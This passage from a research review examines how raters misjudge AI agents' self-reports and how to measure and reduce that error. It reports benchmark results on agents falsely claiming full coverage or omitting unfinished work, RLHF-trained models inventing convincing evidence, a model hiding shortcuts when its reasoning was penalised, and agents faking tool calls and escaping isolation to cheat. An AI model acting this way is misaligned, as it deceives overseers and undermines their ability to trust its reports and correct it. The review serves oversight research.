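| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
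| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as code that stored full payment-card numbers. They then checked how many of these the agents failed to report:

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
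| Covered every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap unmentioned | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, false claim of full coverage | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage thus missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file, mainly because they left relevant evidence unread. When agents had received all the lines relevant to a defect, they reported it 83.2% of the time. Otherwise, they reported it only 1.8% of the time. The jobs also differed in difficulty, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

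Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were harder to spot. A rater who scored these reports by the number of defects found would give the lowest marks, on average, to reports that admitted a gap, even if the rater had no bias against honesty. Training on those scores could still discourage agents from admitting gaps.

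Getting agents to read more reduced the number of misleading reports, but it did not make agents more candid when their reviews were incomplete. In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agents to use subagents or forbade it. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, but omissions rose from about 20% to about 44%, so the share that misled the reader either way rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. As a share of all reviews, misleading reports still fell from 46% to 30.5%, because fewer reviews were incomplete. More capable models in the two families were no better at disclosing gaps.

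These rates describe demanding jobs and may not apply to everyday use. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The benchmark measures what agents wrote in their reports, but no human raters read them, so it doesn't show what raters would believe.

### Silence and testimony

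An omission and a false claim can leave a rater with the same mistaken belief, but they rely on different errors. An omission can mislead a rater who infers nothing from the agent's silence or interprets it too charitably. A false claim relies on the rater trusting what the agent reports, so it can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly about silence.

The OverclaimBench figures allow a rough estimate of how reliably an agent's report showed whether its review was complete. The agents covered every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409 others. The benchmark doesn't classify what the agents wrote after complete reviews. But even if they claimed full coverage every time, only 47% of those claims (366 of 775) were true. In that case, a report that didn't mention coverage would always have meant that the agent had missed files. If the agents instead claimed full coverage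 after half of the complete reviews and didn't mention it after the rest, 31% of the claims would have been true, while 46% of the reports that didn't mention coverage would have followed complete reviews, making silence the better sign of a complete review.

An agent can mislead a rater by making a false claim or by not mentioning unfinished work, and a rater can reliably catch one and still miss the other. Among incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 made a false claim 59% of the time but always mentioned the unfinished work, while Grok-4.6 made a false claim only 10% of the time but didn't mention the unfinished work in 66% of cases. A rater who was suspicious of omissions but trusted explicit claims would have caught most of Grok's misleading reports and none of Opus's.

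Agents also face different risks from false claims and omissions. A rater can refute a false claim by checking the log, but an omission contains no false statement and may have an innocent explanation. Training could therefore push agents towards omissions if raters check claims but ignore what is left out, or towards false claims if raters become suspicious of omissions but never check claims.

Agents can also falsely report success when they misjudge the result. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had models write code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks. At the end of an attempt, the agent could declare success or failure, and a hidden check tested whether it had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 34% or 27%, depending on the software it ran in. These three setups wrongly reported failure in at most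 3% of their successful attempts.

The agents' instructions could have produced this imbalance even without a bias towards good news. Lyu and colleagues told the agents to finish only when the task was complete or they could go no further, so an agent that doubted a real success would probably have kept working instead of reporting failure. The false reports of success are also not necessarily overclaims in the sense used for the file reviews, because the agent's own record may not have shown that the attempt failed.

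### When training made human checkers worse

OverclaimBench tested finished models, so it can't show how training affected their reports. An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), compared small language models before and after training on two tasks. People judged the outputs without being told which version had produced each one.

In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 checkers could read the passage and had three minutes per question. In the second task, the model wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each one. They could write their own tests and run the program.

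For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one version with a specialised reward model, based on earlier human judgements of similar arguments. They trained another with a general reward model, based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two responses. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for them, so they simulated a hurried checker by automatically rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests. Real people then judged the results.

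| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Checkers' error rate, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that checkers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, so this fits the definition of deceptive inflation. The 58.5% error rate is worse than random guessing, since there were only two answers to choose from.

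The checkers seem to have worked at least as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem.

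After training, the models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs often passed all the tests the checkers wrote. Checkers who believe invented evidence are trusting testimony. Those who accept a program because it passes a few simple tests are making something like the error of selection neglect, which is failing to account for how the evidence they see was selected. The experiment didn't measure how much each error contributed.

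Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems with the question-answering training. The reward model saw the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right. The software also cut the passages very short for the model in training. They estimate that this left 86% to 88% of the questions without enough information to answer them, so the model could do little more than guess and argue persuasively. About a third of the programming problems were also truncated.

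Chandna and colleagues then reran the question task with the general reward. They supplied the missing text, switched to a newer model and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with staying near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result.

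The rerun covered one of the three setups and had no human judges, so it didn't test whether people became worse at judging. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers considered the limited information realistic because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

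This criticism makes the experiment weaker evidence about ordinary training. But the same flaw makes it relevant to raters with a partial view, because a reward model without access to the passage is an extreme case of a rater who sees the report but not the work. The experiment suggests what such a rater might teach a model, but not how often this happens when developers take more care.

Commercial models show signs of a similar problem. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the GPT-5.6 models, which were released after that change, were still misleading. The change may have helped, but the benchmark can't show whether it did because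 it includes no version of these models trained without it.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also reduce what a model discloses without reducing the behaviour itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Figures for the run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

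During training, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the undisclosed ones roughly quadrupled, while the disclosed ones fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who judged the model by how often it mentioned shortcuts would have thought it had improved a lot.

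Google also examined a comparable run after removing the penalty's access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. The incident resembles the CUDA example, in which ratings can teach the agent to hide errors. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### The untested link

These findings suggest that agents may learn to write misleading reports because raters interpret silence too kindly and trust what agents tell them, so training rewards reports that benefit from these errors. No published study appears to have tested that whole chain. Finding that agents misreport their work doesn't show that they learned to do so because of a particular rater error.

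Smyth and colleagues say that testing the cause was beyond the scope of their work, but they offer two possible explanations. Evaluators may have rewarded convincing summaries because they couldn't check the work behind them. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always did what they reported. Training would then not have taught the models to distinguish finishing a job from claiming to have finished it, and the misreporting would appear only when the work became harder. In that case, it wouldn't depend on rater error.

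Some false claims may instead come from poor checking. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to review, it sometimes restated the flawed step in its correct form, approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. The model may have reproduced a familiar argument instead of examining the one it was given.

There is more direct evidence that agents sometimes try to influence what an evaluator sees. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. In an investigation cited by Smyth and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents expecting the scorer to inspect their records had tried out ways of tampering with those records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls.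 Raters who check an agent's report against its log therefore can't always assume that the log is genuine. The incident doesn't show which ratings, if any, taught the agents to do this.

A direct test would have two groups of raters score the same runs, with one group reminded to consider what they can't see. Researchers would then train a separate agent on each group's ratings and compare how often the two agents failed to mention gaps. Existing experiments cover only parts of this test. Wen and colleagues compared a flawed reward with a correct one, but the flawed reward could have combined several rater errors. Google compared runs with and without a penalty on written reasoning, but the penalty affected disclosure directly and didn't depend on a rater misinterpreting an omission. Lang and colleagues varied a single belief and saw the agent's behaviour change largely as predicted, but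 they used a formula in place of a human rater.

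## Measuring the error in an evaluation of one's own

An evaluator can measure how badly raters misjudge unseen work by asking them how likely certain off-screen events are, then checking how often those events happened. The methods for establishing what happened come from recent tests of AI agents. The groups that separate one cause of error from another come from experiments with numbers and coloured balls, so using them with agents is an extrapolation. The steps, in order, are:

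1. Record full trajectories, and establish what happened by checking the final state of the files, accounts or databases that the agent worked on.
2. Write down the rule that turns a trajectory into the view.
3. Assign raters at random to the full trajectory or the partial view.
4. Ask each rater for a score, then for the probabilities of named off-screen events.
5. Compare these probabilities with how often the events occurred behind similar views.

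### Establishing what happened

A restaurant's records show whether an agent booked a table, even if the agent is wrong about it. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) used records like these to grade personal assistants in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. They work at Wajo AI, which makes one of the assistants, and they built a simulated world of businesses with their own websites, inboxes and phone lines. After each errand, they check the businesses' records and everyone's mailboxes, and then the agent's actions, because the final state can't show whether the agent asked the user before paying. Language models grade only what these checks can't settle. If a check fails to run, the result counts as inconclusive, never as a pass.

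Even careful grading needs to be checked. Olieslagers and colleagues read all 1,910 exchanges with the simulated user who answered the assistants' questions and found that 11% of its decisions were wrong. They also read all 239 violations that the graders had flagged across six systems. Of these, 96 were clear harms, 15 were grading errors, and 128 were cases that a careful reader could dispute. An evaluator who wants to test raters' beliefs should therefore choose events that can be checked against a record, such as "the tests pass on the finished code", rather than ones like "the agent was careful".

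People can label runs that software can't judge, but their answers are much more reliable for some questions than for others. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students who had the full action history, the screenshots and a marking guide agreed 89% to 99% of the time on whether an agent had completed its task. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of students looking for the step that had caused a long run to fail chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the pairs chose steps that were more than 20 steps apart.

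The labels need to be independent of the agent's own account, or they will contain the same mistake as the raters' answers. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had a language model check coding agents' claims against the agents' logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 66 of those 99 claims and the human coder accepted 36. Raters who believed two thirds of the claims would look perfectly calibrated by the model's labels, but about 30 percentage points too trusting by the human's. The paper draws no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

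Asking a language model is also a poor substitute for checking the final state. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gave five models records of customer-service conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The models did little better than chance at telling false claims of success from true ones, even when Advani removed the agent's closing message or showed them only the user's requests and the tool outputs.

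Rule-based checks also have gaps. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a program with eight rules on runs with known faults from a simulated support desk. The program caught every fault of four kinds but none of two other kinds, because no rule covered the order of tool calls or the text of the reply. An evaluator can find such gaps by planting faults and counting how many the checks catch.

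### Writing down the rule behind the view

The rule for what raters see might be "show only the final message" or "show the first 200 lines of the log". Once the rule is explicit, software can apply it to every recorded trajectory, and the evaluator can check which events affect what raters see. Mohammadi edited correct runs to contain one fault each. For four of the six kinds of fault, the agent's final reply stayed exactly the same. In one example, the agent refunded the right amount without doing the required eligibility check. A rater who sees only the reply cannot tell that run from the correct one, so the rater's best estimate of the probability that the agent skipped the check is the share of runs with that reply in which it did.

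When the agent writes its own report, the evaluator can't state in advance the rule for what the report includes, but can estimate it by comparing many reports with their logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this for thousands of real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and this share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction. Most omissions are therefore routine, and the evaluator needs to find the ones that are more common after a failure than after a success.

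### An example: reports that don't mention the tests

Suppose an evaluator has recorded 1,000 runs by a coding agent and counts a run as a success if the tests pass when software reruns them on the finished code.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report gives a test result | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| Report doesn't mention tests | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| All runs | 700 | 300 | 70% |

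Raters read a sample of the silent reports and say, on average, that the tests have a 65% chance of passing. The right answer is 30%, so the error is 35 percentage points. A rater who ignored the silence would say 70%, the success rate for all runs. On Enke's scale, where 1 is complete neglect, the raters score (65 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 0.875.

As in Enke's experiment, the average can hide a split among raters. It would also be 65% if seven raters in eight said 70% and the other said 30%. The evaluator should therefore look at individual answers, but calculate the neglect score from a group's average or median, because a single mistake can produce an absurd score when the correct answer and the face-value answer are close together. In Enke's data, scores for single answers ranged from −21 to 12.7.

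The score also assumes that raters know the agent's overall success rate. Suppose a rater believes that this agent succeeds 90% of the time. Silence follows 47% of failures and 9% of successes, so it is about 5.4 times as common after a failure. Bayes' rule divides the rater's starting odds of 9 to 1 by 5.4, which leaves about 1.65 to 1, or 62%. A rater who says 65% has interpreted the silence almost correctly and is wrong mainly because of the starting belief. The evaluator can avoid this problem by telling all raters the 70% figure, or by asking them what success rate they expect before they see a report.

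The group that sees the full trajectory shows how much of the error comes from the partial view. If those raters say 36% for the same runs, 6 points of the error remain even when raters see everything, and the other 29 come from the partial view.

The 30% benchmark applies only when raters have a similar view of similar work. In Advani's data, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. An evaluator who pooled these tasks would compare raters with a rate that doesn't match any of the three task types.

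### Asking the right question

An evaluator can't tell from a score alone what the rater believes, which limited the satisfaction ratings in GAUGE. The evaluator should ask directly, "How likely is it that the tests pass on the finished code?" *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that users often changed their idea of a correct result while the agent was working, so a fixed definition of a correct result also matters.

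The wording affects automated judges too. Mohammadi varied what a judge saw and what it had to do separately, which the GAUGE comparison of two automated judges did not. The measure was the share of faulty runs that the judge flagged minus the share of the original, correct runs that it flagged. These are the results for the faults that left the reply unchanged:

| What the judge saw | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
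|---|---|---|
| Only the request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Seeing the steps was necessary, but the instruction still made a difference. The test used one language model, so the effect sizes may not carry over to people.

The subtraction in that measure guards against the common mistake of counting a general tendency to flag runs as detection. In an earlier run, the judge that saw only the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Similarly, raters who give low probabilities to silent reports may understand what the silence implies, or they may be pessimistic about every report. The evaluator therefore needs to include complete reports and check that raters respond differently to them.

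Mixing reports also makes it harder for raters to guess the purpose of the study. If every report has an obvious gap, raters will soon work out that the gaps matter and lower their answers accordingly. Asking about several events, including some that the report mentions, helps too. But any question about the tests reminds raters of them, so it may reduce the error that the evaluator wants to measure. The evaluator can check whether the questions changed how people rate by having a separate group give only scores.

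### When the full trajectory is too long to read

Raters who see the full trajectory are a comparison group, and the evaluator shouldn't treat their answers as the truth. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. Reading them in full would have been too slow, so a language model first suggested where the errors might be, and people checked its suggestions. This is a sensible way to label runs, but a rater who reads only the suggested passages also sees only part of the run.

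People also skip text that is in front of them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read while making preference judgements and found that they covered a little under 60% of the words. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people had about five minutes to judge each result of a web agent. They could see all its messages and screenshots and could search the web themselves, but they were right 73% of the time. A new display that highlighted the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, which was 77%, but their average confidence when they accepted a wrong result rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

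The log can also be wrong. In an earlier study by the same team, an agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Raters may also disagree a great deal. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 people recruited online answered questions about transcripts of agents talking to each other. Pairs of raters gave the same answer 68% of the time in one part of the questionnaire and 76% in the other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.27 and 0.14. Averages from a few such raters would be very unreliable.

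### How many raters and tasks

Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. If every answer were independent, each group would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 10² = 98 answers.

Answers from the same person aren't independent, because some people are trusting throughout and others suspicious. Statisticians call this clustering. If each rater gives m answers, and a share ρ of the variation comes from differences between raters, the evaluator should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 8 answers each and ρ = 0.3, the multiplier is 3.1, so each group needs 304 answers, or 38 raters. Doubling each rater's work to 16 answers would only reduce the number of raters to 34, so recruiting more people helps much more than giving each person more reports.

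Runs of the same task are also alike, which makes the benchmark less precise. Suppose the 200 silent reports come from 40 tasks with five runs each, and half of the variation in success is between tasks. The multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3, so the 200 runs are only as informative as about 67 independent ones. The margin of error around the 30% success rate grows from about 6 points to about 11. Looser groupings can also have a noticeable effect. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, differences between code repositories accounted for between 8% and 16% of the variation in three measures.

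Olieslagers and colleagues ran every task three times and treated the task as the unit of analysis, since repeating a task gives no information about other tasks. To calculate margins of error, their software drew a random set of tasks 10,000 times, keeping all the runs of a task together, and recalculated the result each time. An evaluation with human raters should resample the raters in the same way. If all groups judge the same runs, differences in task difficulty mostly cancel out when the evaluator compares groups.

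The group with the full trajectory will need the most time. In *Counsel* (2026), people who checked flagged errors in full trajectories took about 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 per data-analysis run. At that rate, 304 judgements would take 100 to 150 hours. If a short report takes two minutes to judge, each of the other groups would need only about 10 hours.

### Finding the cause of the error

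Raters may overrate a silent report because they don't notice the gap, because they notice it but assume it's harmless, or because they can't work out how much it should count. Three more groups can help tell these causes apart. All three see the same silent reports as the plain group, and everyone knows the agent succeeds 70% of the time.

One group gets a reminder: "Consider what this report doesn't mention." Another learns that the agent leaves out the test result after 9% of its successes and 47% of its failures. The last group sees a summary of the missing results: "Behind every ten reports like this one, the tests passed in three runs and failed in seven." This group serves the same purpose as Enke's control group.

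These invented answers show the pattern to expect from each cause. The correct answer is still 30%.

| Main cause | Plain report | Reminder | Rule | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 65% | 38% | 36% | 31% |
| Misplaced trust | 65% | 62% | 37% | 31% |
| Miscalculation | 65% | 62% | 59% | 31% |

If the reminder alone lowers raters' answers, they knew what to do but had overlooked the gap. If only the rule and the summary help, raters had noticed the gap but misjudged the agent's habits, perhaps because they thought it omitted good results as often as bad ones. If only the summary helps, raters couldn't combine the figures themselves. If even the summary makes little difference, raters may trust the agent more than the evaluator's figures, or may be answering a different question.

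Real results will usually be a mixture, as they were when Enke tried a reminder. The rule also draws attention to the gap, so the evaluator should compare the group that learns the rule with both the reminded group and the group that gets neither. If a reminder lowers the answers even for complete reports, it has made raters more pessimistic without making them more accurate.

Response times are a poor substitute for these groups. In Enke's experiments, slower participants showed less neglect, but the relationship was weak. Taken at face value, it implies that participants, who spent 48 seconds per task on average, would need about four more minutes to go from complete neglect to a correct answer. The error also isn't simply a sign of careless thinking. When López-Pérez and colleagues didn't tell participants the exact rule for hiding balls, the most reflective ones were more likely to treat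 the visible balls as a random sample.

The evaluator should run all the groups at the same time and assign people to them at random. López-Pérez and colleagues held a single session for each version of their instructions, so anything unusual about one session could look like an effect of the instructions. Enke avoided this problem for the main comparison by assigning people to the two groups at random within each session.

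### Revealing a run in stages

Showing a run in stages can reveal which missing piece matters most. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this with automated judges, not people. The judges scored whether each action by an agent in a simulated household task had helped achieve the goal. They first received the run only up to the action in question, then also its immediate result, then 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of the remaining steps.

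Liu and colleagues ranked the actions within each of 167 runs at every stage for one judge, a model called JEV. The runs averaged about 17 actions. On average, an action's rank had moved 1.95 places from where it started after the immediate result, and 3.30 places from where it started with the whole run visible.

In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet but put it there cold, then took it out to heat it. JEV scored the premature placement 0.79 out of 1 at first, 0.90 when given the immediate result, and 0.60 when given the whole run, so the immediate result moved the score further from its final value. JEV's score for opening the microwave rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The changes in rank show how strongly JEV's judgements depended on how much of the run it was given, but not whether they became more accurate.

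The benefit of seeing the whole run also depended on the question. When Liu and colleagues asked whether each action had helped, JEV scored actions that achieved part of the goal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. When they asked whether the task would succeed, the gap was only 0.05, since every action in a run leads to the same outcome.

An evaluator could first show human raters the agent's final message, then add the list of changed files, the commands with their output, and finally the result of rerunning the tests. Raters would estimate the chance of success at each stage before the last. If their estimates fall sharply when the commands appear, not having seen the commands probably misled them. But people remember their earlier estimates and may stick to them, or may suspect that each new stage will bring bad news. Different raters should therefore start at each of the later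 stages. If their estimates differ from those of raters who reached the same stage step by step, the gradual reveal has affected the estimates.

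## Reducing the error or correcting for it

An evaluator can reduce rater error by asking better questions or providing better evidence, and can sometimes correct for the remaining error when training the agent. The strongest evidence from people rating AI supports letting raters learn the consequences of the AI's behaviour before they score it. Reminders and clear selection rules have helped people judge numbers and coloured balls. Learning methods that allow for a rater's mistaken beliefs have worked in tiny simulated examples.

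### Changing what raters are asked

Changing the rating form is cheap, and several changes have worked in the laboratory:

| Change to the form | Why it could help | Laboratory evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind raters of what is missing | They may know how to allow for a gap but overlook it | Enke's number task | They may also mark down complete reports |
| State the selection rule | They can undo the selection | The urn task of López-Pérez and colleagues | The arithmetic may be too hard |
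| Ask for a guess at each missing value | They have to think about the hidden part | Feiler's newspaper sales | They consider only what the form mentions |
| Tell raters how past runs turned out | They see which omissions hid failures | The number game of Jin and colleagues | A mistake may look like bad luck, as it did in Enke's task |

These experiments did not involve AI agents. The closest test involving ratings of an agent is the driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, in which a single video changed some preferences. The experiment did not test whether the new preferences were better.

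Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge an action by what the agent will be able to do after training, not by what a perfect agent could do. For example, suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who imagines flawless driving will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference could send an imperfect car over the edge. Showing raters a representative set of the agent's runs should therefore help more than showing only its best or worst run.

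People in the number game learned from individual outcomes but not from statistics, so an evaluator should probably tell raters how each run they just scored turned out, rather than send them a monthly average error rate.

A form that asks for probabilities also helps by separating what the rater believes from what the rater values. Suppose a rater would give a bug fix 10 points if the tests pass and 2 if they fail, and thinks there is a 65% chance that they pass. The score should then be 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 2, or 7.2. If tests actually pass for only 30% of similar reports, the evaluator can keep the rater's two values and replace 65% with 30%, which lowers the score to 4.4. The rater has to give three answers instead of one, and the method works only for events that the evaluator thought to ask about. The evaluator also has to measure the pass rate again whenever training changes the agent's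 habits.

The aim should be to make raters accurate, not just more suspicious, because suspicion can lead to overjustification, as it did in the CUDA example.

### Rating after the consequences are known

Raters don't have to predict how a run will turn out if they score it after its consequences are known. Real consequences can be slow to appear, and some are too harmful to test on people, so *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate them.

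In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers in a simulated online shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have three products to choose from. The chatbot had a table of every product's features, but the customer could learn about them only by asking. During training, a larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and chose the better of two conversations. In the standard version, the model judged the conversations without learning how the purchase had turned out. In the hindsight version, it first learned whether the product met its requirement.

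An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by making false claims. A simulator that never receives the conversation will predict the same result for a given purchase, whatever the chatbot said about it. Its predictions don't have to be perfect, since the chatbot can't make them more favorable by lying.

With immediate ratings, the simulated customers became more satisfied as training went on, but the true value of their purchases fell below zero. The trained chatbot falsely claimed, for instance, that two of the televisions had 8K resolution. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true value rose together.

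Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of the two trained chatbots, with 10 per chatbot in each of 10 shopping scenarios. Participants decided whether to buy something and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

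| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

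The first ratings did not show which chatbot misled its customers and which helped them, but the second ratings of the two differed by about a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with the true utility of their decisions.

This is good evidence that delaying a rating can make it more accurate, but a simulated customer supplied all the ratings used in training, and people judged only the finished chatbots. The chatbots also gave shopping advice instead of carrying out long tasks, and the facts were easy to check because a table of features showed, for example, whether a television had 8K resolution. A simulator that had to rely on a coding agent's own report would repeat any false claims in it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes may need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

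Hindsight also leaves some bad advice undetected. People who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer whom the chatbot had talked out of a suitable product would not have learned that it was suitable.

A rater who sees only one outcome can also reward luck. If an agent skips backups and one run in 50 goes wrong, as in the earlier example, the rater will see no disaster 98% of the time. A simulator could generate several hundred outcomes and show the rater the average loss. The shop experiments did not test this extension of the method, and it would work only if the simulator produced such disasters roughly as often as they really happen.

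### Showing more of the run

Some shortcuts have no visible consequences, so raters need a record of what the agent did. Even with that record, they may not find the step that matters.

A better display can help raters look things up. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, July 2026) tested an interface that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and timings. Eight participants each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in this interface and a similar set about another run in a standard dashboard. Both displays contained the same categories of information. Participants took 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 with the dashboard, and their accuracy was 93% and 80% respectively.

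The accuracy gap is partly due to one participant who scored only 50% with the dashboard. More importantly, participants knew from the questions what to look for, and the quiz included hints about where to find it. A rater who doesn't suspect that the agent skipped a check has no reason to look for the missing check. The study therefore shows that people can find known items faster, but it doesn't show that they rate runs more accurately.

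*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of finding what deserves attention. It describes a researcher who asks an agent to investigate why a prompting technique works on some benchmarks but not others. By the next morning, the agent has run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. It has also cut the number of model families from six to two and adopted a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers. Someone who reads only the findings could miss both decisions.

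Atlas displays an agent's run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reasons. Each decision links to the papers, experiments and other files that came from it. In a study with 14 researchers, each participant reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace with a chat and files. Both interfaces included the complete transcript. Participants said Atlas helped them understand the agent's decisions and outputs, and reported a much lower workload with it.

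Users of the new web-agent display were overconfident, which shows that people can feel better informed without being right. A test of Atlas as a rating tool would therefore need to check whether people spot decisions that change the value of the work.

Even a complete record shows only what the agent did, not what it could have done instead. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of an aquarium trip. The agent finds the correct price for state residents, but some of the pupils live out of state. The teacher can check every step and still miss the problem, because nothing in the record shows that residency affects the price.

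An Agentic Path Map shows some of the choices the agent could have made and where they would have led. In one study, 48 participants stated their beliefs about a data analysis question, looked at AI-generated analyses, and stated their beliefs again. Some saw a single analysis with an extreme result, while others saw several defensible analyses. Those who saw several relied less on the extreme result, and their final beliefs were closer to the median of the possible results. Participants rarely suggested a specific alternative themselves.

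This measures how much participants relied on one result, not how accurate they were, because the analyses had no single correct answer. The benefit also came with more mental effort. Showing nine paths instead of three had diminishing returns, and participants reported slightly more useful mental engagement with three. However, someone has to choose which three to show, and if the agent picks alternatives that make its own choice look sensible, the map is also a selected sample.

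### Why more material can make ratings worse

A rater with limited time reads a smaller share of a longer log. If a rater reads 60 lines chosen at random from a log of 600, and only one line reveals a skipped check, the rater has a 10% chance of seeing it. If the agent writes 1,200 lines instead, the chance falls to 5%, although the log discloses as much as before. Training could therefore reward padding even if raters correctly interpret every line they read.

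Raters can also give credit for extra material simply because it is there. If they reward visible effort, as the users of Buell and Norton's travel site did, showing them every tool call will lead them to favor agents that make many calls.

A short summary that starts with the facts most likely to change the score should reduce both problems. It could show the result of rerunning the tests, the files that changed and any actions the agent took without permission, with links to the full record. Software outside the agent's control should produce the summary, because an agent that chooses what goes in it can exploit the same errors as one that writes its own report.

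### Evaluators that gather their own evidence

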